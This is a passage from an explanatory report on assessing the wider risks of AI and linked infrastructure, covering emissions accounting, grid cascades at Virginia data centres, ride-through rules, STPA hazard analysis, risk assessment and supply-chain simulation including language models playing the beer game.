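The 900 tonnes also include 15 from extra orders that cheaper delivery brought in. Without those orders, emissions would have been 885 tonnes, so the shorter routes saved 55. If the planner's own footprint is 5 tonnes, the "net second-order effect" in L.1480's terms is a saving of 50 tonnes. Growth in orders is a higher-order effect, and including it reduces the saving to 35 tonnes.

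| What the carrier counts | Claimed saving (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| This year against last year | 100 |
| Shorter routes against the reference scenario | 55 |
| The same, minus the planner's footprint | 50 |
| The same, minus emissions from extra orders | 35 |

Comparing the actual totals gives the same final figure, since 940 minus 900 minus 5 is 35. An analyst using those totals shouldn't subtract the extra orders again, because the 900 tonnes already include them.

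In a lighter L.1480 assessment, the carrier could publish the 50 tonnes and mention growth in orders without quantifying it, so a careful reader would check the depth of the assessment before comparing the result with anyone else's. If the carrier isn't sure the electric vans would have arrived on time, it should calculate the saving with and without the delay.

### When one harm replaces another

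Even an accurate carbon calculation can miss the main environmental harm. Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water, and some places with plenty of solar power are dry. Suppose moving 100 MWh of computing to a desert site avoids 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide but evaporates 150,000 litres of local water. There is no obviously correct way to weigh one against the other, because the carbon affects the whole world and the water matters most to the people who share that supply.

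*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a design for deciding where to run AI jobs. The design tracks cooling water separately from carbon, so a large carbon saving doesn't hide a water shortage. The analyst would still need to include water used at the power stations and account for whether water is used during a drought or a wet month.

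In aviation, reducing one climate effect can increase another. Aircraft leave contrails when water vapour freezes around particles in their exhaust, and in cold, humid air these can spread into clouds that trap heat. A plane can often avoid such air by flying higher or lower, but this burns some extra fuel.

Google and American Airlines tested contrail avoidance in a randomised trial, described in *Feasibility test of per-flight contrail avoidance in commercial aviation* (Sonabend-W, Elkin and colleagues, 2024). A physics-based model and a machine-learning model predicted where contrails would form, and pilots on the flights assigned to avoidance changed altitude to avoid those areas. Satellite images showed 64% fewer contrails from those flights than from the control group. The adjusted flights burned about 2% more fuel.

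The trial was randomised, which makes it better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, since the weather changes from day to day. However, it was small, and it counted contrails visible to satellites rather than measuring warming. Some contrails cool the planet during the day by reflecting sunlight.

Whether a detour to avoid contrails is worthwhile can depend on the period over which warming is measured. In a hypothetical example, a flight normally burns 20 tonnes of fuel, and the detour burns 2% more, adding about 1.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Without the detour, the expected warming from the flight's contrails equals that from 8 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years but only 1.5 tonnes over a much longer period, because contrails disappear within hours or days while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If the detour avoids 64% of that warming, it saves the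 equivalent of about 5 tonnes over 20 years and 1 tonne over the longer period. It therefore reduces warming over 20 years but slightly increases it over the longer period. An airline could improve both results by diverting only the flights whose contrails are likely to cause the most warming.

Local air pollution is a separate matter. *Air pollution impacts from warehousing in the United States uncovered with satellite data* (Kerr, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) combined the locations of nearly 150,000 warehouses with satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from engine exhaust. It estimated that the warehouses raised nearby levels by nearly 20% on average. Pollution and lorry traffic were higher around warehouses with more loading docks and parking spaces, and the warehouses were disproportionately in marginalised communities.

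This evidence concerns the growth of logistics in general and can't show what AI contributed. It does show that if the carrier's planner brings in more orders, the carrier should check the air beside its warehouse, which could get worse even if national emissions fall. The satellite used for the measurements passes over in the early afternoon, so measuring pollution from the carrier's night lorries would need a monitor on the street.

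### How to spot a bad assessment

If the company that sells the planner advertises "12% lower emissions per parcel", the buyer should ask what the 12% is compared with. A vendor that compares this year with last year may be crediting the planner with savings that came from new vans or a mild winter, and one that gives no baseline hasn't shown a saving.

The buyer also needs the number of parcels, since growth of about 14% would cancel the whole saving.

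Many assessments cover only carbon. In *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, the review cited earlier, energy use and carbon dioxide account for 72% of the environmental studies of AI, while fewer than 5% of studies cover water. Studies that covered water, materials, biodiversity or land tended to reach more negative conclusions about AI. The buyer could ask the vendor for nitrogen dioxide levels near the depot and a list of the materials in the vans' batteries.

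A result from one region shouldn't be applied to another without new emission factors, as the Ontario example shows. When an assessment covers several sites, *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* advises stating whether the factors are average or marginal and using the same kind everywhere. Otherwise, a company could count A's gas at its marginal rate of 400 and B's electricity at its average of 200, and report a saving even though the coal plant burns more coal.

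## Looking for thresholds where linked infrastructure fails

Using an emission factor means assuming that each extra megawatt-hour does about as much harm as the last. This is usually accurate enough, but not when the extra load trips a circuit breaker and cuts power to everyone on the line. An analyst has to look separately for such thresholds and for the links that can carry a failure from one system to the next.

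### Why an elasticity can't predict a failure

The carrier can use customers' responses to smaller price cuts to estimate how they will respond to a 3% cut. Each customer has a different price at which an extra order becomes worthwhile, so total orders change smoothly as the price falls.

Without this averaging, a substation's output can drop suddenly. At the carrier's depot, the neighbours' midnight demand and 34 charging vans add up to 994 kilowatts, and a 35th van raises the total to 1,005. Suppose, for simplicity, that a breaker opens as soon as the load passes the substation's 1,000-kilowatt limit. (Real transformers can usually run slightly above their rating for a while.) The power delivered then drops from 994 kilowatts to zero, and the bakery's ovens shut off along with the van chargers.

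Records from nights with up to 34 vans would show load rising by 11 kilowatts with each van and no outages. An elasticity calculated from them would be accurate but would not predict the failure. To find the threshold, the analyst needs the substation's capacity, the breaker's settings and the load from other users.

### Theories of sudden failure

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied nuclear plants, chemical works and other hazardous technologies in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He called a system tightly coupled if its steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack. A pharmacy that waits for each morning's medicines is tightly coupled to its carrier, while a shop with a week's supply of tinned tomatoes is loosely coupled to its haulier because a late lorry does no harm.

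Perrow argued that serious accidents should be expected in systems that combine tight coupling with complex interactions, where parts affect each other in ways operators can't easily foresee or understand. His theory assumes that designers will always miss some of these interactions. He placed industries on his chart of coupling and complexity by judgement, so an analyst can use the theory to decide where to look but not to estimate the probability of an accident.

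In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled mathematically how failures spread between two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each node has one partner in the other network. It fails if that partner fails or if it is cut off from the largest working cluster in its own network. Losing a power station can therefore disable a computer and cut off other computers, whose failure shuts down more power stations.

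Suppose the links within each network are random, with an average of *k* per node. If a fraction *p* of the nodes in one network survives the initial damage, the share *P* that still works at the end is the largest solution of

$$P = p\left(1-e^{-kP}\right)^2$$

For a single network with no partner, the formula is the same without the square. With four links per node, the two formulas give these results for very large networks:

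| Nodes lost at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

Up to 38%, the linked networks look like a somewhat weaker version of the single one. Another percentage point of damage then destroys both.

The model assumes strict dependence, random links and no batteries, repair crews or operators, and it leaves out how electricity flows through a grid. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) used more realistic models of a power grid and its communication system. In most of its cases, closer links made the grid less vulnerable, because communication helps to control a cascade. The 38% figure therefore can't be applied to a real grid, but two systems that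 each need the other to keep running still deserve a closer look.

Carlson and Doyle's theory of highly optimised tolerance (1999) concerns systems that someone has tuned. Their best-known model is a forest in which a planner leaves firebreaks where sparks are most likely. In a simpler, invented version, a strip of 180 trees has room for 11 firebreaks, which divide it into 12 blocks, and a fire burns the whole block in which it starts. Lightning strikes the western half 90% of the time. Expected loss is lowest with nine blocks of 10 trees in the west and three blocks of 30 in the east. An average fire then burns 12 trees, compared with 15 if all the blocks were the same size.

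If the weather changes and 90% of the lightning strikes the east, the optimised forest loses 28 trees per fire, while the equal blocks still lose 15. Carlson and Doyle assume that the designer knows which shocks are likely and has limited resources for protection. Optimisation then moves protection away from shocks the designer considers rare, so good performance in ordinary conditions doesn't show that the system can cope with unusual ones.

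### Six dips in 82 seconds

Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Three times between 2024 and 2026, many of them disconnected from the grid almost simultaneously after a power line fault.

Two kinds of automatic control were involved in 2024. When a short circuit occurs on a power line, breakers disconnect the line within a fraction of a second, and voltage nearby dips until they do. Many such faults are temporary, for example when a branch touches a wire and falls away, so the equipment reconnects the line after a short delay, which is called automatic reclosing. If the fault is still there, the voltage dips again and the breakers reopen.

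Data centres protect their computers from dips with uninterruptible power supplies, which switch to a battery or flywheel almost instantly. Ride-through is equipment's ability to stay connected to the grid during a brief disturbance such as a dip.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, reconstructs the events of 10 July 2024 in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. At about seven in the evening, a lightning arrestor, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and left a permanent fault. Reclosing equipment at each end of the line then tried three times to reconnect it. The two ends made their first attempt together and the later ones a few seconds apart, so the fault caused six voltage dips in total.

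| Dip | Seconds after the first dip | Duration (milliseconds) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | The arrestor failed |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends reclosed |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | End A reclosed again |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | End B reclosed again |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | End A's last attempt |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | End B's last attempt |

During the dips, local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. The breakers worked correctly every time. A typical battery system in a data centre supplies the load during a dip and returns it to the grid once the voltage recovers.

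But some data centres had another control that counted the dips. Typically, if it detected three within a minute, it moved the whole site to backup power and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, and the utility's equipment had disconnected none of it.

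The outcome depended on the exact settings of the two sets of controls. No minute contained more than four dips, so a control set to act at five dips a minute would not have acted. Some sites also had flywheel systems with diesel engines, which operators usually have to transfer back to the grid manually after any dip that activates them.

Power stations were now producing more than customers were using, which raised the grid's frequency from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047. The frequency took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above normal because less power was flowing through the lines. Operators switched off capacitor banks, which raise voltage, to bring it down. NERC concluded that neither rise reached a dangerous level.

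### A larger loss in two waves

About another 1,500 MW of load left the grid in the same part of Virginia on 17 February 2025. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* describes the largest loss, which came on 22 July 2026. PJM runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, and Dominion Energy is the utility in that part of Virginia.

At 7:56 in the morning, a mechanical failure on a 230-kilovolt line caused a fault, and the protection system correctly took the line out of service. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This loss of load raised the voltage, which caused data centres drawing another 1,099 MW to disconnect. In its preliminary findings, Dominion put the total at about 3,800 MW, which is less than the sum of the two waves. The load on PJM's whole system fell by 3.8%, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW.

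PJM told power stations to produce less and used other equipment to lower the voltage. It brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes that NERC's standard allows.

The second wave makes this a cascade in the strict sense, since the first group of data centres triggered the second group's disconnection. Scaling up the earlier event would have misled an analyst, because that calculation contains no voltage limit and so could not have predicted the second wave. If losing 1,500 MW raises the frequency by 0.047 Hz, losing 3,800 MW might raise it by roughly 0.12 Hz, which doesn't sound alarming.

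These were near misses, because the grid held each time. PJM said in August 2026 that the July event had no significant reliability impacts. When it asked for new rules in November, it said the unexpected transfers had posed serious threats to the grid. The two statements are compatible, but neither gives the size of loss at which the grid would have failed.

### Who was supposed to coordinate the controls

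Reclosing restored lines quickly for the utility's customers after temporary faults, and the data centres' controls kept the computers running for their own customers. The combination caused trouble in 2024 because nobody had checked the reclosing sequence against the counting rule.

This differs from Carlson and Doyle's forest, where the owner of the optimised system suffers when an unexpected shock arrives. In Virginia, the computers stayed on while grid operators had to deal with the surplus power, so the disturbance was an externality of the data centres' protection.

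Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, makes the same diagnosis in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. He argues that no individual setting was wrong. Data centre companies wrote their protection rules when the industry was too small to affect the grid, then copied the same designs from campus to campus. The sites now react together when the voltage dips, which is the same crowding problem as with the midnight chargers.

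Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, blames the data centres more directly. After the 2026 event, he said they are "too sensitive" about voltage and disconnect too early. For 2024, the evidence favours Savalia's explanation, because most of the lasting loss came with the third dip rather than the first. The 2026 event seems to fit Bernabeu's description better. PJM reports only one fault, so a rule that waits for three dips wouldn't explain why nearly 3,000 MW disconnected.

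All of these controls followed fixed rules, and no AI system decided to disconnect from the grid. Neither NERC nor PJM attributes the lost load to AI in particular, since data centres also host ordinary websites and storage. AI adds to the risk by increasing the load that the same triggers can disconnect. According to POWER Magazine, PJM expects its peak demand to grow by about 32 gigawatts (GW) between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for roughly 30 GW of that growth.

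A scheduler that moves computing to the cheapest or cleanest region could concentrate demand further. If it sends 500 MW of computing load to a district where every site disconnects at the same voltage, it may save money and carbon on ordinary days, but a fault that triggers the disconnection would suddenly remove an extra 500 MW of demand from the grid.

### What the grid companies know

Similar events have occurred on other grids. An engineer at ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, compiled a list of them for a webinar by CIGRE USNC (2025), the American branch of an association of power engineers. The list includes a load reduction of about 1,500 MW in Texas and one of 321 MW in Ireland. According to ERCOT's slides, power-electronic loads drop even after shallow voltage dips, and sites with similar dips lose very different shares of their load.

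POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* describes NERC's review of 26 events from January 2023 to September 2025, in which cryptocurrency mines in Texas lost between 17% and 95% of their consumption within milliseconds. That range is so wide that an average is little help in planning for the next fault.

NERC surveyed grid companies about such loads in 2025. According to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*, its report covered 33,282 MW of operating data centre load, and the companies' models couldn't predict the behaviour of about 25,504 MW (77%) in a disturbance. Planners therefore don't know how much of that 77% would disconnect. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) adds that many companies had no process for setting requirements to coordinate protection with large loads, the gap that led to the 2024 event.

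In May 2026, NERC responded with a Level 3 alert, the most urgent kind it issues. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) sets out seven actions for grid companies, which had until 3 August to report their progress. The companies should collect each site's protection settings, including the voltage at which it reconnects and the delay before it does, and study what would happen if many sites disconnected at once. They should also install fault recorders and, where possible, test new sites by raising and lowering the voltage by 10% with the computers running.

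There are no penalties for ignoring the actions listed in the alert, and it doesn't apply directly to data centres. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the American transmission grid, therefore ordered NERC in July to file mandatory standards by the end of 2026.

### Rules for staying connected

Texas acted first, when the state's utility commission approved ERCOT's ride-through rule on 9 July 2026. The rule took effect on 1 August. ERCOT's original proposal, summarised in slides from NERC (2026), covered sites of at least 75 MW where power electronics, specifically computers, make up at least half of the demand. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) describes the approved version, which lets a site use less power during a voltage dip. Once the voltage is back above 90% of normal, the site must return to at least 90% of its previous consumption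 within two seconds.

The rule exempts sites that were operating or had approval to connect by 14 November 2025, and many others that had already signed agreements. Texas also won't fully enforce the requirement for dips to between 50% and 80% of normal until 2028. The rule should limit how fast the problem grows, but it doesn't cover much of the existing equipment.

On 16 November 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve requirements for computing sites of 50 MW or more, including existing ones, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). The rules would take effect on 16 January 2027, and existing sites would have a year to comply. PJM already serves about 10 GW of such load.

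PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), from September, shows how the requirements might work, although the filed version may differ. A site would have to stay connected for at least these times:

| Voltage as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | No time limit |
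| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

The longest dip in July 2024 lasted 0.066 seconds, so all six would have been well within the limit. But the time limits alone wouldn't have prevented most of that loss, because the counting rule responded to the number of dips. The draft therefore bars sites from disconnecting solely because they have counted a certain number of dips. Sites whose equipment needs such a rule must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds, which would just have covered the 2024 sequence.

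PJM says its proposal would have reduced the impact of the 2026 event if data centres had followed it. This is plausible for the first wave. Whether it is true of the second depends on how high the voltage went and for how long, because a site could still disconnect after one second above 110%.

NERC also submitted a proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The October draft covered computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). PJM had said in August that NERC's first standards wouldn't include minimum ride-through times, which PJM expected in 2027. Until then, PJM's own rules matter more.

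### The industry's objections

The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told SAN that NERC's guidance should reflect what data centre equipment can and can't do, and shouldn't single out one industry. It also argues that data centres benefit the grid by encouraging companies to build new power stations.

The complaint about being singled out is weak because wind and solar farms, which used to disconnect during minor disturbances for much the same reason, also went from voluntary guidelines to mandatory standards. New power stations don't address the objection to sudden disconnections, since the 2026 event left PJM with too much generation.

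The point about equipment is stronger. Savalia writes that staying connected lets a disturbance reach further into a building than current designs permit. Some sites need only new settings, but others need changes to software its makers never meant anyone to adjust, or a redesign that takes years. Some existing equipment can't comply at all. That makes PJM's one-year deadline ambitious, and PJM said in its September draft that it was exploring extensions.

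Savalia nevertheless wants the industry to cooperate, partly because planners assume the worst about sites that don't share their settings. ERCOT's guidance is that planners should, when in doubt, model a site as disconnecting after 20 milliseconds below 75% of normal voltage and staying disconnected for the rest of the simulation. In return for the industry's cooperation, he asks utilities to publish their reclosing sequences. This is fair, because operators can't adjust a data centre's counting rule to a sequence they haven't seen.

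### Checks for an assessor

The same checks apply to anything that many people connect to a shared system, including the carrier's chargers.

An assessor should first list the voltage, frequency or loss of signal that makes each device switch off, then find out how many other devices have the same setting. The carrier's forty chargers are harmless to the national grid. But if their manufacturer has sold 100,000 of them at 11 kilowatts each, and half are charging when the voltage dips, one setting determines whether 550 MW of demand switches off. A software update can also give the same setting to devices that used to differ.

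A test with a single dip won't reveal counting or latching rules, so these need a separate check. A latching control stays off once triggered, even after conditions return to normal. The assessor should ask how many events trigger the rule and over what period they are counted, then compare both figures with the utility's reclosing times. Comparing the 2024 timetable with the "three in one minute" rule would have exposed the conflict without any simulation.

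If a person has to reconnect the equipment, the assessor should ask who will do it and how long they will take to arrive. If chargers lock out at half past midnight and nobody reaches the depot until six, the carrier could be left with uncharged vans. A large site also needs a plan for reconnecting gradually. NERC warns that a large block of load reconnecting in an uncontrolled way can disturb the grid again. PJM intends to write separate rules on how fast sites may change their consumption.

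The last check compares the total load that a trigger would disconnect with the reserves available to absorb its loss. For a sudden drop in demand, those reserves are the generation the operator can turn down quickly and the voltage control in that district. Losing 321 MW may be more serious in Ireland than in PJM because Ireland's grid is smaller.

Suppose ten data centres of 300 MW each disconnect from the grid under the same conditions, and the grid operator can safely absorb a sudden loss of 2,000 MW. Each site is within that limit on its own, but losing all ten at once would exceed it by 1,000 MW. The operator would need to find more reserves or have the sites change their settings so that they don't all disconnect together. A joint simulation of the sites and the grid could test whether either measure is enough. The assessor should repeat the comparison whenever a site grows or changes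 its use. In its alert, NERC asks for a new review in such cases, for example when a cryptocurrency mine becomes a centre for training AI.

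## Analysing and simulating interactions before deployment

Checking each trigger separately can miss failures in which several controllers work correctly but give conflicting instructions. An analyst can look for these conflicts with a hazard analysis on paper or with a simulation. The paper analysis shows which instructions could do harm and why, and it mainly needs people who know the system. A simulation estimates the size and timing of an effect, but it needs data and covers only the links built into it. It usually makes sense to do the paper analysis first, so that the simulation includes the right links.

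Schön and colleagues want governments to require assessments of systemic risk before any large-scale deployment of AI. Many more companies would then have to choose an assessment method.

### Four steps at the depot

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts use it to find situations in which nothing enforces a limit that would prevent harm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method's four steps, which also work for the parcel carrier's depot.

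Suppose the carrier installs a charging optimiser, a conventional program that charges ten vans at a time from midnight. At ten in the evening, the route planner assigns vans to rounds and assumes that all forty will be ready by eight the next morning. The carrier has also agreed to stop charging whenever the grid operator asks, because electricity is sometimes scarce on cold nights.

The analyst begins with the losses, which are outcomes that the people affected want to avoid. Here, patients might go without medicines, or homes and businesses might lose power. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. This example has three:

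- A van leaves without enough charge for its round.
- The load on the substation exceeds 1,000 kilowatts.
- Demand on the wider grid exceeds supply.

Turning each hazard around gives a constraint, such as "every van must have enough charge for its round before it leaves".

The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who can instruct whom and what information comes back. As a table, it looks like this:

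| Controller | Instruction it can give | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | Stop charging for a set period | Supply and demand on the wider grid |
| Charging optimiser | Start or stop a charger | Battery levels, departure times, the operator's requests |
| Route planner | Send a van on a particular round | Travel times, completed deliveries |
| Depot manager | Override any of the depot's software | Alarms, but only after arriving at six |

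The table already shows two gaps that could cause problems. The charging optimiser receives no data on how much power the neighbours are using, and the planner receives no data on whether the vans have charged.

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each instruction could be unsafe. It might be missing, harmful in the circumstances, badly timed, or in force for the wrong length of time.

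| Instruction | Missing | Harmful when given | Badly timed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop charging | The grid runs short of power | The vans have no spare time to charge later | The request arrives too late for the vans to charge beforehand | The pause is so long that the vans can't catch up |
| Start a charger | A van isn't ready by eight | The substation has no room for the extra load | Many chargers start together when a pause ends | Charging stops before the van has enough for its round |
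| Send a van on a round | Nobody delivers the medicines | The van has too little charge | The round gets longer after the van has finished charging | Not applicable |

The last step is to write loss scenarios that explain how these unsafe instructions could come about. In one, the depot stops charging from two until six at the operator's request, which eases a shortage on the wider grid. Ten vans are ready by two. The other thirty each need two hours of charging and must leave at eight, so the optimiser starts all thirty at six, which adds 330 kilowatts. The neighbours are getting up and using 700 kilowatts. The total reaches 1,030 kilowatts and overloads the local substation, so the breaker opens and the bakery loses power.

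The carrier could prevent this by giving the optimiser a live reading of the substation's load. But with only 300 kilowatts available, the optimiser can charge 27 of the 30 vans. The planner assigned the rounds the evening before, so one of the three uncharged vans may be carrying the pharmacy's medicines. The planner therefore also needs the battery levels early enough to move the medicines to another van.

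A two-hour request would have caused neither problem. The depot could have charged fifteen vans at a time from four o'clock, using only 165 kilowatts. The carrier should therefore negotiate the maximum length of a request before signing the agreement.

No component fails in either scenario. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) similarly argues that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still contribute to a hazard.

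### STPA in AI projects

Engineers have used STPA for years in aviation, rail and car design, and several recent publications extend it to AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to the most advanced AI models. One resulting constraint is that safeguards must always match what the deployed model can do. If the model's capabilities exceed what the safeguards can handle, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The carrier needs a similar rule, because a charging limit that is safe for forty vans may not be safe for sixty.

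*E-LENS* (2025) applies STPA to AI ethics and includes loss of fairness among the possible losses. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) discusses STPA as a way to design AI into an industrial safety system from the start, which costs less than refitting the system later.

Evidence that the method prevents harm is limited. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, analysing the reliability of a service. Google concluded that finding the defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, this is Google's own retrospective judgement, and it concerns reliability rather than harm to outsiders.

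STPA also produces a lot of paperwork. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes having language models do some of the repetitive work. This could save time at the depot, but a language model working from the carrier's documents would leave out the bakery unless they mentioned it.

### Adding probabilities

STPA doesn't show which of its scenarios are likely. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a chain of events will occur and how much damage it will do. It became prominent during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to find the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core.

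For the depot, suppose the grid operator makes six four-hour requests each winter. After a request, the substation overloads at 6 a.m. if the neighbours use more than 670 kilowatts, which they do on one winter morning in three. Cold weather causes both the requests and the high demand. If the neighbours exceed 670 kilowatts on two out of three mornings after a request, the depot should expect four overloads a winter, rather than the two it would expect if the events were independent. Treating linked events as independent is an easy mistake, and it matters most in connected infrastructure, where one cold night affects everyone.

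*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why traditional probabilistic risk assessment doesn't transfer easily to AI. An engineer can calculate a power network's risk of failure from the failure rates of its transformers and breakers, but a neural network has no comparable parts, and its behaviour can change with every update.

Assessors look for hazards by systematically examining a system's capabilities, its knowledge, and what its surroundings allow it to do. They then trace the paths between those features and harm in society, working both forward from the features and backward from the harm. They break uncertain scenarios into smaller parts, compare them with reference examples, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

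Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because precise probabilities would be misleading for events with little or no history. For the carrier too, an estimate of "between one and ten overloads a winter" is enough to justify fixing the charging software, and it is correct whether the true figure is two or four. The bands still depend on judgement, so the written reasons deserve more attention than the total on the report card.

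### Choosing a kind of simulation

Three kinds of simulation are common for connected systems:

| Method | How it works | What it needs | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| System dynamics | Tracks totals, such as stock or vehicles, and the flows that change them | Starting totals, delays, and the strength of each response | Will growth in orders fill the substation before a bigger connection arrives? |
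| Agent-based model | Gives each driver, household or firm its own rules and lets them affect one another | A realistic population, its decision rules, and the setting where its members meet | What happens if every carrier in the city buys this planner? |
| Co-simulation | Runs separate models of different domains in step and passes results between them | A working model of each domain, a list of values to exchange, and a common clock | Can the vans, chargers and substation cope with a four-hour request? |

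System dynamics is the quickest way to turn a causal map into numbers, but its totals hide differences between people, which an agent-based model keeps. If the agent-based model's rules involve chance, the analyst has to run it many times, since each run gives only one possible outcome. Co-simulation is useful when each field already has a model that its engineers trust. For the depot, a traffic model would simulate which vans had returned, the charging software would select which to charge, and a network model would calculate the load on the substation. The three would exchange results every few minutes of simulated time.

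*The Value of Day-Ahead Coordination of Power and Natural Gas Network Operations* (Pambour, Sopgwi and colleagues, 2018) co-simulates national-scale electricity and gas networks by connecting a conventional optimiser that schedules power stations to a physical model of pipeline gas flow. The cheapest electricity schedule can require many gas-fired stations to start at about the same time, which draws gas faster than the pipelines can deliver it. When the two simulated operators coordinated their plans a day ahead, the gas network cut off much less gas during such periods and its compressors used less energy. A model of the electricity grid alone would not have shown either effect.

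The interval at which models exchange values limits what a co-simulation can reproduce. If the interval is five minutes, the simulation will miss voltage dips as short as those that disconnected Virginia's data centres.

### How orders swing along a supply chain

Supply chains are a good test of these methods because researchers have studied their feedback for decades using equations, simulations and experiments with people. The best-known result is the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more at each step away from the customer.

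Suppose a shop forecasts weekly sales of tinned tomatoes from their average over the last *p* weeks. It keeps enough stock, including cases on order, to cover *L* weeks at that rate, where *L* is the lead time. Each week, it replaces what it sold and adjusts its stock to the new forecast. If *D* is weekly demand and *q* is the order, then

$$q_t = D_{t-1} + \frac{L}{p}\left(D_{t-1}-D_{t-p-1}\right)$$

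If a shop has a two-week lead time and bases its orders on a five-week average of sales, a rise in sales from 100 cases to 110 for a single week leads it to order 114. Five weeks later, the busy week drops out of the average and the shop orders only 96, even though its customers have been buying 100 a week since the busy week ended.

If demand varies independently from week to week, the variance of orders (the usual measure of their spread) compares with that of demand as follows:

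$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)} = \left(1+\frac{L}{p}\right)^2+\left(\frac{L}{p}\right)^2 = 1+\frac{2L}{p}+\frac{2L^2}{p^2}$$

For *L* = 2 and *p* = 5, the ratio is 2.12. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) prove in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* that the ratio is at least this large under such a rule, and it can be larger if the shop also adjusts its safety stock. Averaging over ten weeks instead of five lowers the bound to 1.48. Doubling the lead time to four weeks, while still averaging over five, raises it to 3.88.

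Analysts should check how their software counts the lead time. The open-source simulator *deepbullwhip* (Arief, 2026) adds one period for the interval between orders, so a two-week shipping delay counts as three weeks in the formula and the bound becomes 2.92.

The swings multiply when every firm in a chain reacts similarly. Arief points out that if each of four stages triples the variance, it grows 81-fold overall. In his simulation of a four-stage semiconductor chain with long lead times, the variance grew 427-fold on average. He describes a similar pattern in the chip shortage of 2020–2022, when a moderate rise in demand for home-working electronics set off rounds of panic ordering. A glut followed, and by 2023 the price of memory chips had dropped by a double-digit percentage.

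Better forecasts don't necessarily solve the problem. Arief cites research in which machine learning improved forecast accuracy by 20% but left inventory costs unchanged or raised them, because running out cost far more than holding spare stock. Another remedy is to order only part of the shortfall each week. The supplier then receives steadier orders, but the shop's stock can vary more, so a planner judged only on smooth orders could let the shop run out.

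### Language models play the beer game

The beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, lets people experience the bullwhip effect. Each week, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory decide how much to order from the next stage. They pay for unsold stock and for orders they can't fill. Shipments usually take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave all four roles to language models. They ran the 25-week game 30 times with each model, always with the same customer demand and instructions, and compared the results with those of more than 100 students.

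| Model in all four roles | Average total cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

GPT-5 mini's average cost was 33% lower than the students', and untrained Qwen's was 77% lower. But in an unlucky run, a firm using GPT-5 mini could have paid more than twice the average, even if its customers behaved no differently.

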